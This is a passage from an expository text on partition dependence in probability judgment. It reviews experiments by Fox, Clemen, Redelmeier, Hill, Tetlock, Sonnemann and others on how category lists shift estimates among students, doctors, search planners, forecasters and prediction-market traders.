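If people start by giving each category an equal share and then adjust for what they know, those who know more should adjust further. Fox and Clemen tested this with business students who had studied probability. Each student estimated where two stock indices, the American NASDAQ and Indonesia's Jakarta index, would close at the end of the year. For each index, they divided 100% among four ranges. Three of the ranges covered values up to 4,000 for one index, but only one did for the other. The remaining ranges covered higher values.

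In the chapter in Zwick and Rapoport, the students' median rating of their own knowledge of the Jakarta index was 0 out of 10. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when this was one range and 75% when it was the total of three, exactly what they would get by dividing 100% equally among the ranges. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 out of 10, and their answers were 25% and 50%. Knowledge had halved the gap between the two versions to 25 percentage points, which is still large for people with training in probability.

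Fox and Clemen also questioned members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise the methods that use such estimates. They asked how many members the society would have in five years. One version offered a single category for more than 1,000 members and four for lower numbers, and the median probability given to more than 1,000 was 12%. The other version offered one category for 1,000 or fewer and four for higher numbers, and the median for more than 1,000 was 27%.

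These answers give rough values of w in both formulas, if we assume that the two groups in each comparison had the same evidence.

| Question | Equal shares in the two versions | Median answers | w, linear | w, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

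The comparison between the two indices is more informative because the same students answered about both in the same session. The society's members differed from the students in both training and knowledge of the subject, so we can't tell which of these explains their lower w.

In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich controlled what participants knew by showing them objects that flashed on a screen, each in one of four shapes and one of two colours. Participants then estimated how common each shape and colour had been. As Fox and Levav describe the results, estimates moved towards 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colours, even when a shape and a colour had appeared equally often. The shift was smaller when participants saw more repetitions at a slower pace, but it did not disappear. Because the experimenters knew the true frequencies, they could measure the error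 in these estimates, which nobody could do for the students' stock index forecasts at the time they were made.

A person's w also depends on the question. Suleymanov reanalysed an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues (2017), in which people estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. His model raises each probability to the power λ and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so λ is roughly equivalent to 1 − w. The best-fitting λ was about 0.23 for 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court, which means a strong pull towards equal shares. It was about 0.69 for 308 Berkeley students, whom Suleymanov considers more sophisticated about probability.

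For the Berkeley students, λ changed greatly with the categories. With three categories (fewer than five heads, exactly five, and more than five), λ was 0.05. The students gave each category a probability of about a third, although the true probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%. With five categories (up to three heads, four, five, six, and seven or more), λ was 2.17, and the students' answers were further from equal than the true probabilities are.

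Suleymanov suggests that λ reflects how confident people are about the comparison they are making. The students may have been sure that five heads was more likely than four or six, but unsure how it compared with a wide range such as six to ten. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, since the experiment didn't measure confidence. It does mean that a value of w estimated from one set of categories may not hold for another.

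### Are the categories a hint?

People might take a hint from the categories, as they might from the doctor's question about malaria. This objection applies to the Decision Analysis Society question, where the lowest range was 400 or fewer members in one version and 1,000 or fewer in the other. A member who didn't know the society's size could reasonably take the ranges as a clue.

The stock-index experiment largely avoids the problem. Each student saw both sets of ranges, and the last digit of their telephone number determined which set belonged to which index. The students therefore knew that the ranges had nothing to do with the index, yet their answers for Jakarta matched the equal shares exactly.

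In an experiment described in the Zwick and Rapoport chapter, Fox and colleagues also told participants that the categories were arbitrary. Participants divided financial aid among students from families in six income brackets, and could give any bracket 0% or 100%. They gave families with incomes up to $75,000 an average of 96% of the aid when five of the six brackets covered these incomes, but 48% when only one did. This shows that categories can strongly influence people even after they are told the categories are arbitrary, but because participants were judging fairness, it doesn't show how people estimate probabilities.

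It is less certain that people start from equal shares and then adjust, since they could instead form an opinion first and hedge it towards equality. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb suggest testing this by distracting people, since distraction should strengthen the pull towards equal shares if adjusting takes effort and weaken it if hedging takes effort. They cite one experiment with each result. People memorising numbers asked for more equal shares of a common resource in the first, but spread their choices less evenly over bowls of sweets in the second. Neither experiment measured probability judgments.

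### How the account differs from support theory

In support theory, listing an event's parts raises its judged probability by bringing more evidence to mind. Fox and colleagues think it does so because the event then takes up more of the categories. Fox and Clemen separated the two explanations by asking how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top in *Business Week*'s next ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within the question didn't raise the answer, presumably because everyone had already thought of them. Giving each school its own category did raise the total for schools other than Wharton.

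This counts against forgetfulness as the explanation, but it doesn't refute support theory's formulas. Since its 1997 revision, the theory has allowed a list of the parts to have the same support as the heading while the parts judged separately have more in total. But it doesn't explain why the parts should have more when nobody has forgotten them, or why so many answers should be exactly 1/7 or 1/4.

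Support theory predicts that the ratio between two categories' probabilities stays the same when the other categories are split, provided the two keep the same descriptions. The linear formula predicts that the ratio will change. Suppose someone would give one category 40% and another 10% from the evidence alone, and w is 0.3. With three categories, the formula gives 38% and 17%, a ratio of 2.2. With ten, it gives 31% and 10%, a ratio of 3.1. Suleymanov's model keeps the ratio fixed if λ is constant, which makes it a special case of support theory. But he found that λ varied for the coin tosses, which violates support theory's prediction.

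Other findings favour support theory. In the study with five murder suspects, the total of the judged probabilities rose when new evidence incriminated all of them. The equal-share account can explain a total above 100% if people judge each suspect separately as guilty or not guilty, which moves each answer towards 50%. With a w of 0.3, the total is 145%. But evidence that incriminates all five equally leaves p at 20% for each, so the total should stay at 145% unless w changes.

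It is harder to tell which theory explains the answers to the homicide question. If readers of the longer description, "by an acquaintance or by a stranger", still compare homicide with accident, there are still only two categories. In that case the equal-share account, unlike support theory, predicts no change. But some readers may treat the two kinds of homicide as separate categories, which would raise homicide's equal share from 1/2 to 2/3. A theory that depends on the categories in people's heads can explain many results this way after the fact. It is easiest to test when the questioner fixes the categories or when people give exact equal shares.

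Fox and Rottenstreich's log-odds formula combines the two theories by using the ratio of support values as the evidence odds. Suppose a theatre manager is judging whether tonight's performance will be cancelled, and "cancelled" has a support of 1 while "goes ahead" has a support of 9. With two categories and a weight w of 0.3 on the prior odds, the manager's answer is 18%. If naming illness, a power cut, a flood and other causes in the question raises the support for "cancelled" to 1.5, the answer becomes 22%. If each of the four causes then gets its own category, the prior odds rise from 1 to 4, and the total for "cancelled" becomes 30% even if the evidence stays the same.

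In this example, better recall accounts for the first four percentage points of the increase and the number of categories for the other eight. Someone who saw only the 18% and the 30% could attribute the whole increase to either cause by assuming a large enough change in support or a large enough w. Fox and Levav acknowledge a similar difficulty in their baseball experiment. The second wording gave students a third possibility to count, but it may also have made them think harder about how the Dodgers could lose one of the games.

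## Do specialists, forecasters and markets show the same effects?

Students judging next week's weather or a stranger's job prospects have little relevant experience and usually lose nothing by answering carelessly. A mechanic, a doctor or a trader with money at stake might overlook fewer possibilities and be less inclined to divide probability equally among the options listed. Researchers have tested all these groups, as well as search planners and political experts, and found similar effects in each, though of very different sizes.

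### Why a car won't start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. The failure goes at the top of the diagram, and branches lead down to its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided the delays among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches removed. All participants were warned that the named branches probably didn't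 cover every possibility.

When a branch is left out of the tree, its problems belong under "all other problems". People who see the shortened tree should therefore give that category as much as people with the full tree gave to it and the missing branches combined.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
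| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, gave "all other problems" about half of what it should have received, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, but the groups were too small to measure the difference well (only 13 mechanics saw the full tree). The estimates of what the category should have received also come from other participants' answers rather than repair records, so they measure consistency, not accuracy.

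In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start in general. The missing branches therefore affected the estimate for the whole event as well as how people divided it.

The shortened trees had four categories instead of seven, which could explain part of these results. If people gave every category an equal share, the missing branches and "all other problems" would together receive 4/7, or 57%, in the full tree, and "all other problems" would receive 25% in the shortened one. But the students gave it less than 25%, so a pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the results.

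The linear formula gives a rough limit on how much the number of categories could explain. It implies that no category in the full tree can receive less than w/7, where w is the strength of the pull. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave mischief 2.5%, so their w was at most about 0.18. That pull would explain at most 6 of the 23 percentage points missing from the mechanics' "all other problems". For the students, who gave mischief 5.1%, the same calculation gives a limit of 11 or 12 of the 33 points missing in the first row of the table. Most of the gap must have another cause, unless the pull was much stronger with the shortened trees.

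Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible causes:

- People may fail to think of the missing problems (availability).
- They may be unsure which category a problem belongs to (ambiguity). A loose battery terminal could count as a battery fault or a starting fault, for example, and someone who sees no "starting" branch may put more problems under "battery" instead of "all other problems".
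- They may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included every important cause (credibility).

Russo and Kolzow tested the third explanation by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. They also had people come up with causes and, separately, sort causes into categories. Availability was a general problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. People had firm ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. This is evidence against the idea that people merely take a hint from the list.

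Thinking of more causes can lower an estimate if the causes are hard to think of, which complicates the memory explanation. In Ofir's experiments, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to think of only a few reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who had to think of many. The longer task felt harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

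Ofir found this reliance on ease of recall mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. They were also more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, although they still gave "all other problems" too low a probability. This agrees with the difference between the mechanics and the students.

Knowledge helps less when nobody has thought of the missing cause. A mechanic who sees no ignition branch can still remember that ignitions fail. But at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had designed several safety systems to be independent, yet their control cables ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core. Slovic and colleagues use the fire as an example of a kind of failure that experts tend to overlook. If an analyst omits such a branch,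 only the residual category covers it, and the car experiments suggest that people will give that category too low a probability.

### Doctors' diagnoses and prognoses

The junior doctors who diagnosed abdominal pain had to divide 100% among their categories, so raising the figure for one illness meant lowering it for another. A doctor who estimates the probability of only one illness doesn't have to make this trade-off.

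Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four possible outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years.

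These outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their probabilities should total 100%, but the averages add up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). The two most hopeful outcomes alone account for 124%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so the physicians overestimated both the patient's risk of dying soon and the chance of a long life.

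Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain this effect, since every physician knows that a patient who survives this year may die in a later one. Redelmeier and colleagues think the question drew attention to one period and away from the others. They had told the physicians that other physicians were judging other outcomes, so those answering had less reason to treat the question as a hint.

A pull towards 50% on each question could also help explain the total of 164%, but either the pull differed between outcomes or something else raised the total. If the pull were equal, the linear formula would need a w of 0.64 to produce 164%, and no answer could then be lower than 32%. The physicians gave death in hospital 14%, which allows a w of at most 0.28 and therefore a total of at most 128%.

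Redelmeier and colleagues also tested whether people simply favour whatever the questioner mentions, the explanation that Brenner and Koehler rejected. They gave 149 final-year medical students in Toronto the same description of the farmer. Half estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated the chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, which counts against that explanation. The comparison would be stronger if the Tel Aviv physicians had answered the same questions, because the Toronto students had much less experience.

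Another of their experiments tested whether a longer list of diagnoses changes what people recommend. A further 148 Toronto students read about a patient with a fever and a headache who had lupus, an immune disease, and was taking steroids. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other also listed four more serious conditions: two inflammatory ones, an infection inside the skull, and bleeding around the brain. A CAT scan can help diagnose those four but is not a normal test for sinusitis. Of the students who read the short list, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

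Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the difference to sinusitis seeming more likely when it was the only illness listed, but they didn't ask these students for probabilities. The students may have thought sinusitis equally likely in both versions and ordered more scans because the long list reminded them how serious the alternatives were. Some may have read the longer list as advice. The experiment shows that a list can affect treatment, but not how much of the change came through judged probability.

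Averages can also hide large differences between doctors. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which physicians estimated the probabilities of several causes of a patient's chest pain. The judgments of 65% of the physicians were subadditive.

### The search for a missing hunter

Hill studied people who plan searches for those lost in the wilderness. Planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each. They also assign some probability to "the rest of the world", which is everywhere outside the search area. Teams usually search the most likely segments first.

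At a search and rescue conference, Hill interviewed 32 men with formal training in this method, who had planned about 26 searches each on average. They considered a fictional deer hunter who had gone missing in Nova Scotia. Rivers and lakes surrounded most of the search area, so the hunter could have left it in only a few places. Each planner first estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he was outside it. Half then estimated a probability for each of five segments inside the area, while the other half did so for each of five ways of leaving it. Finally, everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

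| What the planners judged in parts | Whole, before | Sum of the five parts | Whole, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter is inside the search area | 81% | 107% | 85% |
| Hunter has left the search area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

In both groups, the sum of the parts was much higher than the first estimate of the whole. For the ways of leaving, it was almost four times as high. Yet the planners barely changed their estimate of the whole. Those who had just given the five ways of leaving a total of 72% still put the overall chance that the hunter had left at 22%.

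An analyst who had collected only the five separate estimates would have reported a probability more than three times as high as the planners' final answer. Since the hunter was fictional, we can't say which figure was better. The planners may also have kept their second answer close to the first to seem consistent.

Some of the 72% may come from planners misunderstanding the question. When the interviewer asked for the probability that the hunter had left near a certain trail, a planner might instead have estimated how likely he was to have gone that way if he did leave. Those estimates should add up to 100%, not 19%. The individual totals had a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, as we would expect if planners had read the question in different ways. This misreading would have less effect on the segments inside the area, because the planners already thought the hunter was probably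 there, and the total for those segments rose by only 25 or 26 points.

Experience did not reduce the effect among the planners. Hill compared 16 men who had planned at least 15 searches with 16 who had planned 10 or fewer. The sum of the estimates for the parts exceeded the first overall estimate by 42 points in the experienced group and 36 in the other. Eight of the experienced planners raised their overall estimate after considering the parts, compared with three of the others. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but both were in the opposite direction from what we would expect if practice removed the effect.

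Even the small change in the overall estimate could matter in a real search. After a team searches an area and finds nobody, planners use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to lower the probability that the person is there and raise it for everywhere else. Suppose each full search has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is inside the search area. A planner who starts with a 22% probability that he has left will raise it to 53% after two failed searches. A planner who starts with 14%, the final average among those who had judged the segments, will reach only 39% and will need a third failed search to pass 50%.

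Hill had earlier concluded that when teams fail to find a lost person in reasonable time, the most common reason is that they expand the search area too late. The standard procedure may contribute to this delay because it divides the search area into segments but leaves "the rest of the world" as a single category.

### Political experts and forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost twenty years and compared them with what happened. Collins reviews Tetlock's book on the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock divided them by thinking style into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and accept that some conflict. Foxes made the more accurate forecasts.

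Tetlock also asked some of the experts to work through detailed scenarios. One exercise, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, concerned the possible break-up of Canada. When the experts answered the basic question, their probabilities added up to 100%. They then judged many separate scenarios that combined different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

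The habits that usually made foxes better forecasters may have harmed them here. Collins notes that foxes are more likely to see the case for opposing outcomes. Someone who can find a good argument for almost any scenario will give many scenarios a substantial probability, much as the detective's new evidence made every suspect look guiltier. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada will hold together can dismiss all the break-up scenarios.

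Even after the foxes scaled their probabilities back to a total of 100%, their forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the hedgehogs. Rescaling restores the original estimates only if considering the scenarios raised both probabilities in the same proportion. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After considering the scenarios, the expert gives those in which Canada stays together a total of 90% and those in which it breaks up a total of 60%. Dividing both figures by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 40%, twice the original estimate.

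Superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, might do better. There seems to be no published experiment in which they answer the same question with different sets of categories, and their accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the foxes had a good record too. Some participants in the tournament were warned in training not to give mutually exclusive outcomes a total above 100%. A forecaster could follow that advice and still be partition dependent, because 50% for each of two categories and 25% for each of four both add up to 100%.

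### Prediction markets

Markets might correct individuals' mistakes. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 65 cents for a $1 contract implies a probability of about 65%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it, so the people with the best information should have the most influence.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four sets of market data. They ran two of the markets as experiments, which let them change the categories. The other data came from existing markets.

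The laboratory experiment had 192 participants, who traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The experimenters divided the possible values of each quantity, such as a temperature, into four ranges. One group of traders saw the two lowest ranges combined into a single contract, while the other saw the two highest combined. In an example from The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study, a contract for a temperature of 20 to 23.9°C in Münster, Germany, traded at 35.4% and one for higher temperatures at 49.6%, a total of 85%. In the other group, a single contract covering both ranges traded at 70.7%.

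Across all the events, the separate contracts' prices summed to an average of 26.7 percentage points more than the combined contract's price for finance, 22.9 for sport and 14.9 for the weather. Each group had three contracts, so the equal share for two ranges was 67% when they traded separately and 33% when they traded together. If prices in each market added up to about 100%, the linear formula gives a w of roughly 0.8 for finance, 0.7 for sport and 0.45 for the weather. These values indicate a strong pull towards equal shares, similar to that in business students' stock index forecasts, even though the traders had money at stake and could learn from one another's prices.

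The temperature ranges, like the days of the week, cannot have reminded anyone of a forgotten possibility. In a Caltech news article, *Psychology Influences Markets*, Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, attributes the bias to attention: "Whatever we're thinking about, seems more likely". The published study describes it as a pull towards an equal share for each range, and the prices fit both explanations.

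In the second experiment, in 2006, 456 people traded on how many games basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals football teams would score in the World Cup. For example, some participants saw separate contracts for the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games and 8 to 11 games, while others saw one contract for 4 to 11. Participants also stated their own probabilities, and their totals for the separate ranges were higher than those for the combined range by a median of 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football. The effect remained after several weeks of trading and news.

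Caltech describes the third set of data as 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs. Traders bet on the values of official economic statistics, so many were probably professionals with good information. Their prices predicted the statistics reasonably well, but the prices for different ranges of values were too close to equal.

Nobody changed the ranges in these markets to see whether the prices changed too, so the evidence is weaker than in the experiments. Traders may also have paid more than a contract's fair value for insurance. For example, a company that would lose money in a recession might knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out on bad economic news. This could raise the price of an unlikely bad result without anyone misjudging its probability, but it wouldn't explain a high price for an unlikely good result.

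### Long shots at the racetrack

The fourth data set covered 6.3 million horse starts in races from 1992 to 2001. The researchers studied pooled betting, in which those who backed the winner divide all the money bet, minus the track's cut. A horse's share of the bets therefore gives the public's estimate of its chance of winning.

Economists have known for decades that people bet too much on long shots (horses with little chance of winning) and too little on favourites. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) report that bets on horses with odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked on average. A horse at exactly 100 to 1 with that average return would win about 0.4% of the time, while its odds imply about 1%. The track's cut accounts for part of this difference.

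If judgments are pulled towards equal shares, the error should depend on the number of runners. Suppose a horse has a true chance of 5% and w is 0.1. In a race with five horses, the equal share is 20% and the linear formula gives 6.5%. In a race with eleven, the equal share is 9% and the formula gives 5.4%. Sonnemann and colleagues likewise found that bettors overestimated long shots more in smaller fields.

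Contrary to Caltech's account, a horse's chance of winning generally depends on how many others it runs against, since a horse with ten rivals has more to beat than a horse with four. The fair comparison is between horses that win equally often but run in fields of different sizes. Even then, races with few runners may differ in other ways, such as the quality of the horses or how much the public knows about them. The researchers could not add or remove horses to test the effect of field size alone.

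Snowberg and Wolfers distinguish two main explanations for why people bet too much on long shots. Gamblers may judge the chances correctly but enjoy risk, so they accept a poor average return for a small chance of a large win, or they may misjudge the chances. Enjoyment of risk doesn't obviously explain why the number of runners should matter, because a bet at 20 to 1 offers the same prize in a small field as in a large one. The field-size result is therefore stronger evidence of misjudgment than the general preference for long shots is.

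*Parallax and Tax* (2019) raises another possibility, that bettors may put too much money on long shots because they trust the racetrack's "morning-line" odds, not because they misjudge the chances themselves. An oddsmaker sets these odds before a race to predict how the public will bet, and they overstate the chances of long shots and understate those of favourites. But this would explain the effect of field size only if the oddsmakers' errors were larger in small fields, and the oddsmakers could be partition dependent too.

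Bookmakers' odds are hard to interpret for a different reason. Bookmakers set their own prices instead of pooling the bets, and they make a profit by offering odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100%. Suppose the odds on a football match imply a total of 105% for a win, a loss or a draw, but 140% for all the possible scores. People may overestimate each score when they judge it separately, or the bookmaker may charge a higher margin on exact scores, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

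### Why traders left the bias in place

In the Münster example, the separate contracts and the combined contract were in different markets with different participants, so nobody could trade one against the other. A trader with access to both markets could have made a profit without knowing anything about the weather, by selling the two separate contracts for a total of 85 cents and buying the combined contract for 70.7 cents. If the temperature went above 20°C, the trader would owe a dollar on one of the separate contracts and receive a dollar from the combined one. If it stayed below, no contract would pay. The trader would keep 14.3 cents in either case.

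Within a single market, traders can't make such a guaranteed profit from the bias. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, and w is 0.3. The linear formula gives prices of 17%, 31% and 52%, which add up to 100%. A trader who realises that the first price is too high can sell that contract for 17 cents and gain 7 cents on average, but will lose 83 cents one time in ten. To correct the price, such traders need confidence in their own estimates and enough money to survive the losses. They must also avoid the bias themselves, even though the people who set up the market showed them the same list of categories as everyone else.

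Sonnemann's dissertation, *Do individual judgment biases diminish in markets?*, concludes that partition dependence can persist even when many informed traders have a financial reason to be accurate. The evidence for this is strongest where the experimenters controlled the categories. Sonnemann and colleagues also argue that no alternative theory explains all four of their results, although a special explanation might account for any one of them. That is a good reason to prefer partition dependence as a single explanation, but the results could have different causes. For example, demand for insurance could have affected the economic markets, and misleading morning-line odds could have affected the racetracks. Even then, the two experiments would show that categories can change prices.

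Prediction markets have grown much larger since then. The Sling (2026), citing Statista data, reports that trading on the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket totalled over $20 billion in April 2026, nearly two-thirds of it on sport. Larger markets attract more professional traders, who can quickly remove a gap like the one in Münster when both versions of a question trade side by side. But when a platform offers only one set of categories, traders have no second price to compare, even in a very large market.

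## When does added detail leave a judgment unchanged or lower it?

Listing an event's causes can also make the event seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Under support theory, the longer description should never receive a lower probability, so the result contradicts one of the theory's basic assumptions.

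### Typical and untypical examples

In their 2001 experiment, Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples affects judged probability. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States questions about people like Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets (as opposed to loving all pets)". A second group read "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical example of a pet that a child might hate, and a third read "hates horses or some other types of pets", which names an untypical one. The last two groups read the original question after spending a minute memorising a word list that included either "tarantulas" or "horses".

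| What the students read | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Untypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| Typical example in the memory task only | 55.1% |
| Untypical example in the memory task only | 55.0% |

Answers changed noticeably only when the question included the untypical example, which lowered them by about 12 percentage points. Students who had just memorised the same example answered much like those who had seen no example. Having a possibility in mind therefore doesn't seem to be enough to change an estimate, which counts against the idea that lists work simply by reminding people of possibilities.

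In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) suggest that such results occur because people interpret a category as its typical members. A person who is asked about pets Sarah might hate probably thinks of spiders and snakes anyway, so naming tarantulas adds nothing. Naming horses makes the person consider horses, perhaps instead of spiders, and the judged probability falls. In their experiments, which included questions about a businessman dealing with "England, France, or some other European country", naming typical examples had no effect, while naming atypical ones lowered the judged probability.

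However, an atypical example should raise an estimate if it seems more likely than the examples it replaces. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) reports that the 2004 experiments supported this too. It could explain the earlier trial result, since a hung jury seems quite possible once someone mentions it. Estimates of time follow a similar pattern. *Unpacking estimates of task duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) found that naming atypical long steps made a task seem longer, while naming other steps could shorten the estimate or leave it unchanged.

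Support theory could accommodate these findings if people sometimes average the support for an event's parts instead of adding it. Suppose a hotel manager is judging whether a guest will complain. The support is 8 for a complaint about noise, 6 for a complaint about cold food, and 7 for no complaint. If the manager adds, the support for a complaint is 14 and its judged probability is 14/(14 + 7), or 67%. Mentioning complaints about the carpet, with a support of 1, raises the probability to 68%. If the manager averages, the support for a complaint is 7 and its probability is 50%, and mentioning the carpet lowers these to 5 and 42%.

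Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add the support for an event's parts when they think about frequencies or reasons, and average it when they judge by resemblance. In an experiment they cite about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, people found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second description includes the first. The pattern did not appear when people judged the probability that a randomly selected American had one of these jobs. This is a reason to ask about a large number of cases where possible, though many one-off events don't belong to an obvious group.

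### Similar and varied examples

The wording of a list may also change which event people think they are judging. A reader of "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" might suppose that the questioner means only Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be reasonable. To prevent this, Sloman et al. and Hadjichristidis et al. stated the alternative in the question, as in "as opposed to loving all pets".

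Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai tested whether this precaution works. They gave 102 Italians lists of either similar or varied examples and asked whether other cases belonged to the same category. For three of the twelve categories, people who had read similar examples interpreted the category more narrowly, so stating the alternative doesn't always prevent misreading.

In their other experiments, varied examples led to higher estimates. In one, 494 people judged the probability of an event described with either similar or varied examples. The average estimate was about 61% for similar examples and 66% for varied ones. The difference did not seem to depend on misreading, because earlier experiments had found a comparable effect for categories that people interpreted correctly.

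It isn't clear why variety raises the estimate. People who had read varied examples then thought of cases from slightly more subcategories, 3.0 on average compared with 2.8, but this did not explain their higher estimates. Neither did the number of cases they thought of or how easily the cases came to mind.

### When a list feels complicated

Some lists lower an estimate for reasons other than typicality. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came to mind easily. They attribute this to the effort of processing the longer description, which people take as a sign that the event is unlikely.

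A shop owner might judge "the delivery will come on a weekday" more likely than "the delivery will come on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday". The longer wording doesn't remind the owner of any forgotten day, but it takes more effort to read, which can lower the estimate. A list that brings a new cause to mind can raise the estimate, but it can also lower it by making the event feel complicated. Whether the estimate rises or falls then depends on which effect is stronger.

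Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers judged a product more likely to fail after imagining reasons for failure. But as they imagined more reasons, their estimates stopped rising and began to fall. The difficulty of thinking of further reasons may have lowered the estimates, as in Ofir's experiments.

Listing the probability of each part can also lower the estimate for the whole event. In 2023 Karmarkar and Kupor reported 13 experiments on what they called the Unlikelihood Effect. In one scenario, the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. Some participants saw only this total, while others saw how it divided among seven kinds of flea, at roughly 8% each. Those who saw the smaller figures judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor thought that small numbers lead people to think of the whole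 outcome as unlikely.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people with very low answers accounted for much of the effect. They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Participants who mentioned the 58% showed no effect, while the others showed a strong one. Some participants had averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Reminding participants of the total or helping them with the arithmetic reduced the effect and sometimes removed it.

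The lower average therefore came partly from a minority who misunderstood the problem. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that everyone had become a little less worried about the fleas.

### When two opposites total less than 100%

In all these experiments, people judged an event as a whole. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999), reported conditions in which people also gave probabilities that were too low when they judged an event's parts separately. Even the probabilities they gave to two opposite outcomes could add up to less than 100%. Hadjichristidis and colleagues say this finding concerns possibilities for which people see little evidence.

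Suppose one person is asked how likely it is that the first of two obscure rivers is the longer one, and another person is asked the same about the second river. Each may find no reason to think their river is longer and answer 40%. Each has treated a lack of evidence for one river as evidence against it, without noticing that there is no evidence for the other river either.

Support theory's basic formula cannot produce this result, because it makes the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% for pairs of opposites. They revised the formula to allow for the possibility that people process the hypothesis in question differently from its alternative.

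A simplified version of the idea multiplies the alternative's support by a weight, k:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + k × s(B))

Suppose both rivers have a support of 1. If k is 1, each gets a judged probability of 50%. If k is 1.5, people treat the alternative as stronger than it is, so each river gets 40% and the total is 80%. If k is 0.5, people partly neglect the alternative, so each river gets 67% and the total is 133%.

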